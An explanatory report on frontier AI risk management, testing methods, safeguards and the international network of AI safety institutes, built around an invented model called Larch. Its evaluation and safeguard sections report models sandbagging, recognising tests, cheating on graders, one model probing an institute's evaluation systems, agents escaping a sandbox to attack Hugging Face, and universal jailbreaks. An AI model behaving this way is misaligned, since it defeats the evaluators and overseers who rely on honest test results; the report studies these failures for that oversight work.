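# Standardising technical AI risk management and the future of the international network of AI Safety Institutes

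## What AI risk management, standards and AI safety institutes are

AI risk management means identifying the harm an AI system could do, making that harm less likely or less severe, and watching for it during training, testing and use. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Private companies build nearly all frontier models. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are technical bodies that study and test these models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union joined theirs in an international network (the Network). Its members want to test models in ways that others can repeat and compare. A method that many organisations share can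 become a standard over time if they agree on it.

### Risk, and the loop for managing it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, applies an older definition of risk to AI. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. When both can be quantified, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply them. A fault with a one in ten chance each year of costing £1 million has an expected loss of £100,000 a year. A fault with a one in a thousand chance each year of costing £1 billion has an expected loss of £1 million a year, ten times as much, even though it probably won't happen in a given decade. Hardly anyone has such numbers for frontier models. NIST warns that there is no consensus on how to measure AI risk robustly, and that failure to measure a risk is not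 evidence that it is either high or low.

In practice, risk management is a loop. An organisation identifies risks, puts mitigations in place, monitors the system, decides whether it can accept the remaining risk, and begins again when something changes. Publications describe heavily overlapping activities, but they divide the work differently, and the field does not yet share a vocabulary for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) separates identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), whose actions need not be carried out in order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts deployment decisions under risk evaluation, ahead of mitigation, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) arranges practices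 by the stages of a system's life.

### One model through the loop

The developers of a hypothetical model, Larch, notice during training that it repairs software faults far better than its predecessor did. Finding a fault to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so they suspect that Larch could help with cyberattacks.

The team starts with threat modelling, which means mapping step by step how a harm could happen: who would attack, what they would attack, and where they now get stuck. The team chooses to model a criminal group of modest skill that wants to get into a hospital's network. The severity is plainly high, and the likelihood depends partly on how much Larch adds to what the group could already do with existing tools. Some companies call this added risk marginal risk.

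To estimate that, the team runs an evaluation, a set of tasks given to a model under fixed conditions to measure what it can do or tends to do. Larch gets twenty practice networks with no internet connection and breaks into three. An engineer then gives it better tools and more time, and it breaks into eleven. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do at the level that matters is called capability elicitation. A score means little without the settings used to get it, since they can change it this much. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, also looks for weaknesses that the fixed tasks would miss.

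The company also brings in a third-party evaluator, an organisation other than the developer that tests a model. Larch breaks into seven of the evaluator's own twenty practice networks. It is impossible to say whether this contradicts the company's result of eleven, because the networks, tools and time limits all differed. The difference matters because the company has made an if-then commitment: if a model breaks into more than half of the networks, the company will not release it without stronger protection. Larch exceeds that threshold in the company's test but not in the evaluator's.

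The company uses its own figure and turns to mitigation, which covers any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. A technical mitigation is called a safeguard. The company trains Larch further to refuse requests for help with attacks, and adds a filter that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. It also checks the identity of customers who want Larch's security features. Bengio and colleagues call such layering defence-in-depth, in which one layer can still work when another fails. If the refusal training stops nine in ten harmful requests and the filter stops nine in ten of the rest, one in a hundred gets through. That figure holds only if the layers fail independently. If every phrasing that gets past the training also gets past the filter, one in ten gets through.

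The next step is monitoring. The company gives Larch to a few dozen customers, and staff and software check for signs of misuse, such as an account that keeps asking about the defences of a network it does not own. The company can then close the account or end the trial.

To decide on release, management compares the residual risk (what remains after mitigation) with the company's risk tolerance (how much it is ready to bear). It may ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Here it releases Larch to vetted security firms and holds back the general release. NIST's framework sets no figure for tolerable risk, but it advises stopping development and deployment when a risk is unacceptable, until someone can manage it. Decisions to accept risk are the least developed part of current practice, and Bengio and colleagues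 found no established mechanism for validating them before release. In the invented case, the company set the threshold, chose which test counted and accepted the residual risk.

Four months later, a customer connects Larch to a new tool, and Larch gets into networks it could not get into before. The earlier result was for Larch without this tool, so the risk management cycle starts again.

### Policies, guidelines, laws and standards

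A developer's instructions for managing AI risk can come from several kinds of document. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies for their most capable models during 2025, usually calling them Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. A guideline is advice that organisations may ignore, such as NIST's framework for AI risk, which NIST is now revising. A law binds everyone it covers, as the European Union's AI Act does for developers of the largest models.

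A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out common terms, methods or requirements that its participants have agreed on. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. One example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published jointly in 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adapts its life-cycle stages from that standard and others so that its recommendations fit with existing rules.

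These documents can have the same technical content but differ in who has agreed to a test and who has to run it. For example, Larch's twenty networks could appear in a company policy, then in a guideline, then in a standard, and finally in a law that cites the standard.

### What a common method buys

Car safety shows the advantage of agreeing on standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, measures the effects on the dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency also rates cars out of five stars. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, most US manufacturers willingly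 take part and advertise their ratings.

Because the cars went through the same test, a buyer can compare a four-star car with a five-star one, whereas nobody can compare Larch's seven with its eleven in that way.

A common method also saves work across borders. If two governments trust the same test, one can accept the other's result without repeating the test. Otherwise, a company may have to prove that its product is safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions, which CSIS describes as inefficient and often prohibitively costly. Governments could use the same measurements and still set their own safety thresholds, as CSIS notes they do for cars and aircraft.

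Standards also help auditors, who formally review a model's performance or an organisation's compliance with standards, policies and procedures. Without a standard, an auditor can still check whether a company followed its own policy, but a company with a lax policy passes easily.

AI has little of this so far. According to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, governments, companies and research organisations increasingly develop their own methods, which makes it far harder to compare results and learn from each other. This is partly due to a lack of coordination and partly because AI is much harder than a car to test in a standard way.

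AI technology changes within months. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the year to February 2026, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Developers keep refining models after the initial training, and can raise performance further by letting a model use more computing power for each answer. As models improve, most come to score near the top of a given test. The test then no longer distinguishes between them, and a standard built around it would certify very little.

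A frontier model also has no single purpose. Crash engineers know roughly what a car is for and how it tends to go wrong, but the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know what customers will do with it. Evaluations therefore miss risks that arise in new fields and from new tasks.

The hardest problem is that a model, unlike a car in a crash test, may behave differently when it is being tested. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They also exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Stricter rules for running the test would not solve this, because ten laboratories could follow the same procedure, get the same score, and all be wrong about how the model behaves once people use it.

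### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government or government-mandated body that studies and tests advanced AI. CSIS lists three functions: technical research, testing models in cooperation with their developers, and guidance for the public and private sectors. One government body rarely does all three, and CSIS attributes the combination to the speed of AI development and the number of open scientific questions. The US centre is a fairly typical case. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological or chemical weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

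Most institutes cannot compel a developer to do anything. Wählisch (2026) draws this lesson from the British experience in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, an opinion piece on the institute that Germany decided in June 2026 to create. An institute may find a dangerous ability and still have no power to make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for another round of testing. It sees the model only with the company's consent, and the company could refuse next time if the institute criticises it harshly. The company can also mention government testing in its publications without disclosing what the testers found. The EU AI Office, which represents the European Union in the Network, has a stronger legal position because the AI Act tasks it with developing codes of practice for developers of the largest models.

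Three of the bodies that matter most here have changed their names, and older documents use the older ones.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| The US centre | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by mid-October 2026 |
| UK AISI | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
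| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, from December 2025 |

The source for the first American name change is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which NIST dates to June 2025. The newest name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A few weeks earlier, an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The dates for the other two bodies come from two UK government press releases, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven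 forward*.

In 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as guidance for third-party evaluators and a way to make their results more comparable. As defined above, it is a guideline, well short of a standard. The Network began as an American initiative, and most developers of the largest models are American companies. But ABC News reported that by November 2026 the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Can methods this immature be standardised, and can the Network do it if the United States loses interest?

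## How models are tested for dangerous abilities, and why the results are uncertain

An evaluation's score depends on a series of choices. The testers pick a threat and the ability that would make it worse, find or write tasks that need this ability, set up the model, run it and grade what it did. They then estimate how far chance could have moved the score, and someone uses the score to argue how large the risk is. A mistake at one step carries over into the later ones and usually can't be detected from the final score.

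### From a threat to a set of tasks

The team testing Larch, the invented model, started from a criminal group of modest skill that wants to get into a hospital's network. To design a test, the team has to decide what such a group lacks. It might be skill at breaking in, money, patience or a safe way to collect a ransom. If the team settles on skill at breaking in, that skill is the construct, the ability that the test should measure.

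The twenty practice networks measure this skill only if getting into them takes much the same ability as getting into a hospital's network. A test that measures what it is meant to measure has construct validity. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this into two conditions for tests of agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question (task validity), and the marking should show a success if and only if the agent solved the task (outcome validity). Of ten popular agent tests, seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity. One of them, τ-bench, includes simulated airline customers who make impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A program that could not look up a ticket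 or read a rule, and returned an empty answer every time, passed those tasks and scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Automated tests are easy to repeat, but UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* calls them potentially "broad but shallow". The institute uses them to decide where to send expert red teams. It also lists human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search.

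Automated testing favours tasks that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that this selects for clear-cut work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has started to address the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its newest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. One of them revealed a weakness that coding problems alone would have missed. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

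### Broken and leaked tasks: the SWE-bench audits

Even a well-chosen set of tasks can contain errors. Developers also train models on large amounts of public text, which may include the test questions and their solutions. This contamination raises a model's score without making the model more capable.

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability for two years, and it had both problems. It consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and discarding the bad ones. The company also tracks progress on such tasks under its policy for dangerous capabilities, so errors in the test could affect decisions about safety.

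OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they rejected many correct fixes. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

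About 82 of the full 500 problems (16%) are faulty, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. The slowdown may therefore reflect flaws in the test more than limits in the models. The maximum score could be even lower than 84%, because the engineers did not audit the other 362 problems.

Contamination can raise a model's score above such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

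OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers found 249 (34.1%). The company estimates that about 30% are broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete repairs passed. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that top score must come from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

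OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark, which gives the company an interest in how people interpret it, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient. OpenAI's engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and without those OpenAI's estimate falls to about 25%.

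### Setting up the model and running the test

Real models can gain as much from better tools and more time as Larch did. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. The methods include using prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line, and keeping the best of several attempts. A tester who leaves them out may report that a model lacks an ability that a determined user could bring out within days.

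How powerful the test set-up should be depends on which attackers are the concern. UK AISI notes that attackers differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. For a criminal group of modest skill, the relevant score is the one such a group could get from the model. A government worried about a hostile intelligence service should test with far more effort.

Models can fail tests for reasons other than a lack of ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from published evaluations in which errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. It also re-examines τ-bench's airline tasks, counting a task only if the agent solves it in all five attempts, and finds that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the agents' results on this measure by nearly 50%. Models may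 also decline to try. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK AISI review of 6,390 transcripts, in which one model had refused about 30% of its tasks. If refusals are marked as failures, a model that could help an attacker looks harmless. When a model has no successes in many attempts, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers to suspect the task or the marking before they conclude that the model is incapable.

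Outside testers usually reach a model through the developer's servers, where connections can drop or request limits can slow the agent until it runs out of time. Websites in WebArena, a popular test, had such limits, which prevented agents from completing tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend that evaluation software detect interruptions and stop the run. Otherwise, service failures are counted as model failures. Testers also need to know which version of the model is running. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to both the final model and a "railfree" version.

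All this takes time that evaluators often don't have. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

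### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can raise or lower its score. The model may follow rules more carefully in a test of behaviour than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do worse in a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly. In another instance, o3 considered underperforming but then gave the honest answer. Someone who saw only that answer could not have known that o3 had considered underperforming.

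How much this distorts current results is unclear. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, believes that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models while the models believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for a long-term goal beyond the task. Both can be right, because a model may recognise a test and try only to pass it, which is enough to spoil the measurement.

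Testers can make the practice environment more realistic, which makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested but cannot rule this out. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but a model does not always write down the reasoning behind an action. If a model fails to break into a network, testers need some reason to think it tried before they conclude that it lacks the ability.

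### Cheating, and three scores for one model

A model may also pass a test by cheating. UK AISI defines cheating as reaching a task's goal by an unintended route, through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. This definition does not imply any intent to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in December 2025, use a broader definition, under which a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the designers built it, even if it breaks no stated rule. They distinguish solution contamination, such as finding the answer online during the test, from grader gaming, in which the model exploits the automatic marking.

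Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's records. Models cheated in at least 0.3% of runs on one set of hacking exercises and at least 4.8% on another, where they crashed a server by flooding it instead of using the security flaw that the task was about. Attempts were more common. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system, and every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. During one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

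METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the treatment of cheating can affect results. METR gives a model software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had run in its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

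| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Each method has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it might have. Counting it as success assumes that finding the answer is equal to doing the work. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval becomes so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The best choice also depends on the threat. A stolen answer is no evidence of programming skill, but someone worried about cyberattacks might well count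 breaking into the marking system as evidence of ability.

Whether evaluators count shortcuts as successes also affects comparisons between models, because models cheat at very different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Counting shortcuts as successes penalises the models that keep to the intended task, as NIST points out.

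Testers have to find cheating before they can treat it consistently. Asking the model is unreliable, because in UK AISI's experiments models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute combines an automated monitor with manual review of transcripts, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour.

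Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts a reviewer would have to read to check a test for serious faults. Suppose that 5% of the transcripts contain a serious fault and that a human reviewer recognises 80% of the faults. The reviewer then has a 4% chance of finding a fault in each transcript, and the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is 0.96^75, or just under 5%. A reviewer who reads 75 and finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. An automated scanner that detects only half the faults would have to check about 120 transcripts to give the same confidence. These numbers apply to one model on one test, so each new model needs its own review.

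### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions, and one scores 60% while the other scores 66%. The second looks better. But the 100 questions are only a sample of all the questions that the testers could have asked, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error describes the typical size of this variation. For the difference between two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions each, it is

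√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

With scores of 0.60 and 0.66 on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points, which is larger than the observed difference of 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −7 to +19 points, so the first model could easily be the better one. With 1,000 questions and the same scores, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 10, so the evidence favours the second model. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

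The formula assumes that the questions are independent and that each model gets its own sample of them. If both models answer the same questions, comparing their answers question by question often gives a smaller error. If many questions are similar, the error is larger, because a model that fails one will probably fail similar ones.

Tests of dangerous abilities often have far fewer than 100 tasks, because each task may need its own simulated network. Larch got into eleven of the company's twenty networks and seven of the evaluator's twenty. The gap between these success rates is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15, so chance alone could explain it even if the two sets were equally hard. The company's threshold was half of the networks, and the company would need about 400 networks to distinguish a true success rate of 55% from one of 50%.

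Testing a model on more tasks makes the result more precise, but it doesn't correct a systematic fault, as there would be if 30% of the tasks were broken. METR's usual method, for example, gave a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, which contains neither of its other two estimates. The interval accounts for chance under one scoring rule, and the choice of rule made a larger difference.

### From a score to a risk

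Even if Larch's 55% is exactly right, it is not an estimate of risk. Risk also depends on who tries to use the model, whether they can get access, what they can do with its help, how good the victim's defences are and how much damage follows.

Suppose 100 criminal groups want to use Larch against a hospital, and each group that can use it competently makes one attempt. If half of the groups get access, half of those are competent, and defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is about seven (100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55). If one in ten gets access, one in five of those is competent, and defenders stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the expected number is about 0.1. The score of 0.55 is the same in both cases, but the expected numbers differ by a factor of more than 60. Neither figure is yet the marginal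 risk, and neither accounts for the damage an attack would do.

Testers rarely measure these other quantities. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI cautions that its simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. This is a problem of external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test. A model that gets through an undefended network might fail against a guarded one. It might also do better with help from a skilled person.

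The most thorough attempt to measure one of the missing quantities, the user's skill, comes from biology. Models do very well on written biology tests and outperform experts on some of them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to such models helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

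The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI help completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. A post hoc analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but they make a very large effect unlikely.

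The trial was too small to answer its main question reliably. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

Strong test results may have translated into so little practical benefit partly because written tests mostly use precise questions written by experts, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Better-trained users might have got more out of the same models, so part of the gap between test results and practical benefit may be due to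 elicitation.

The trial used the models of mid-2025, and frontier models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and they did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. They found that those models, despite high scores on written biology tests, did not give this group of beginners a large advantage. The trial does not show how much a current model would help beginners or trained biologists. It is also hard for a trial that recruits 153 people for eight weeks to keep pace with new models, and two came out while this one was running.

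### Deciding with imperfect tests

Evaluations are useful despite these uncertainties. Conrad Stosz, who leads governance work at the research non-profit Transluce, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Without tests, a company would still have to decide whether to release a model, but it would be guessing.

Testers can also show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If Larch breaks into a realistic network without cheating, it has the ability, at least under those conditions, and better elicitation can only strengthen the conclusion. A failure is harder to interpret because it might come from poor tools, a refusal, sandbagging or a faulty task rather than a lack of ability.

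A rough measurement may be enough when the decision does not depend on the exact value. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, a nearly fivefold range. It still judged the model a low-risk step from its predecessor for the threats under study, partly because it saw no risk-critical change in the model's design or training. Larch's result, by contrast, is so close to the company's threshold that the test cannot show whether Larch has crossed it. The company could build several hundred more networks, but it would be prudent and much cheaper to act as if Larch had crossed the threshold.

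After its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR still judged that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Combining several weak sources of evidence in this way is reasonable, but the judgement depends partly on information from the company being evaluated. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR discloses this and warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

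This openness helps readers judge how much to trust a result if evaluators all report the same things: which version they tested, for how long, with what tools, and how they scored cheating. AEF-1 covers test conditions and conflicts of interest. The Network's 2026 guidance recommends recording models, settings, prompts and scoring methods, but it applies only to automated evaluations that use existing tests. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, it does not cover agents, uplift studies or the interpretation of results.

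## How safeguards are built, and why their strength is hard to measure

If the company treats Larch as having crossed its threshold, its own commitment forbids a general release without stronger protection. Similarly, under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. Judging whether safeguards are sufficient requires measuring how well they hold up against people who are trying to get round them.

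### What each layer acts on

The most common safeguards, refusal training and filters, act on the exchange between user and model. Many filters are separate AI models, and some check both the request and the answer before the user sees it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, links such extra layers to significant progress, particularly against biological misuse. But a filter built for biology may not stop misuse in other subjects, and a filter weaker than the model it guards may not understand a language or code that the model does. Developers also ban malicious users and pay people who report ways to get past the safeguards.

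Data filtering acts earlier than refusal training. The developer removes texts on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and trains the model not to reveal it. The AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that filtering can keep out harmful abilities and preserve harmless ones, but it is unclear how precisely this works in practice. Filtering would suit Larch badly because the dangerous skill is also the useful one.

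Restricted access limits who can use a model and what they can do with it. Larch's developer released it only to vetted security firms. The type of access also matters, because a customer who is allowed to train the model further, or to use it without some of the filters, can open up weaknesses that are hard to fix.

All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the filters or identity checks. Companies protect the weights with ordinary computer security. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, penetration tests (in which testers try to break in) and a bug bounty programme to protect its training environments and algorithmic secrets.

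Isolation protects the outside world from the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network boundaries that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company has its strongest models try to escape. It no longer relies on isolation alone, because in July 2026 its agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Isolation also matters less once people use a model for practical work, because an agent needs files and tools to be useful. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as intended.

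Strict isolation is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research faced significant costs and delays, and that many training and evaluation jobs were still on hold in August, waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

### Models whose weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run, study and alter them. Most safeguards do not survive this.

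| Safeguard | What it acts on | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's answers | Users can remove it cheaply |
| Filters | Requests and answers on the developer's servers | Users can switch them off |
| Data filtering | What the model learns | It stays in place, but users can train the model further |
| Restricted access | Who uses the model, and how | The developer can no longer exclude anyone |
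| Security of the weights | Theft | Nothing remains to steal |
| Isolation | What an agent can reach | Whoever runs the agent decides |

The developer also can't repair a weakness found later, because it doesn't control the copies people have already downloaded. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for UK AISI, puts open-weight models at 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Data filtering is the most promising safeguard for these models because it changes what is in the weights, although someone who has the filtered-out texts could try to train the knowledge back in.

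Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in ability. If that gap persists, a dangerous ability that a company safeguards well today will be available in an open model without safeguards within a year. The institute still sees value in the delay because it gives defenders time to prepare, for instance by using the same ability to find and repair faults in hospital networks. On this view, a safeguard that attackers will eventually get round can still be worthwhile if defenders use the delay.

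### Attack success, expert effort and wrongful refusals

Researchers most often report the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that testers get a model to meet. If testers try to obtain 100 forbidden answers and get four, the rate is 4%.

Another measure is the time an expert needs to defeat the safeguards. UK AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. They have found one for every system they have tested. In tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, finding one took ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the later one. This is good evidence that safeguards can slow down a skilled attacker even when they do not stop one.

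Expert time is still an imperfect measure of a safeguard's strength. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required the testers to invent something new. If they had published it, the next attacker might have needed only minutes, so the seven-hour figure applies only to the first attacker. Expert time also doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a beginner could have used them.

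The strength of a model's safeguards also varies by type of misuse, so no single figure describes the whole model. Davies contrasts five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences.

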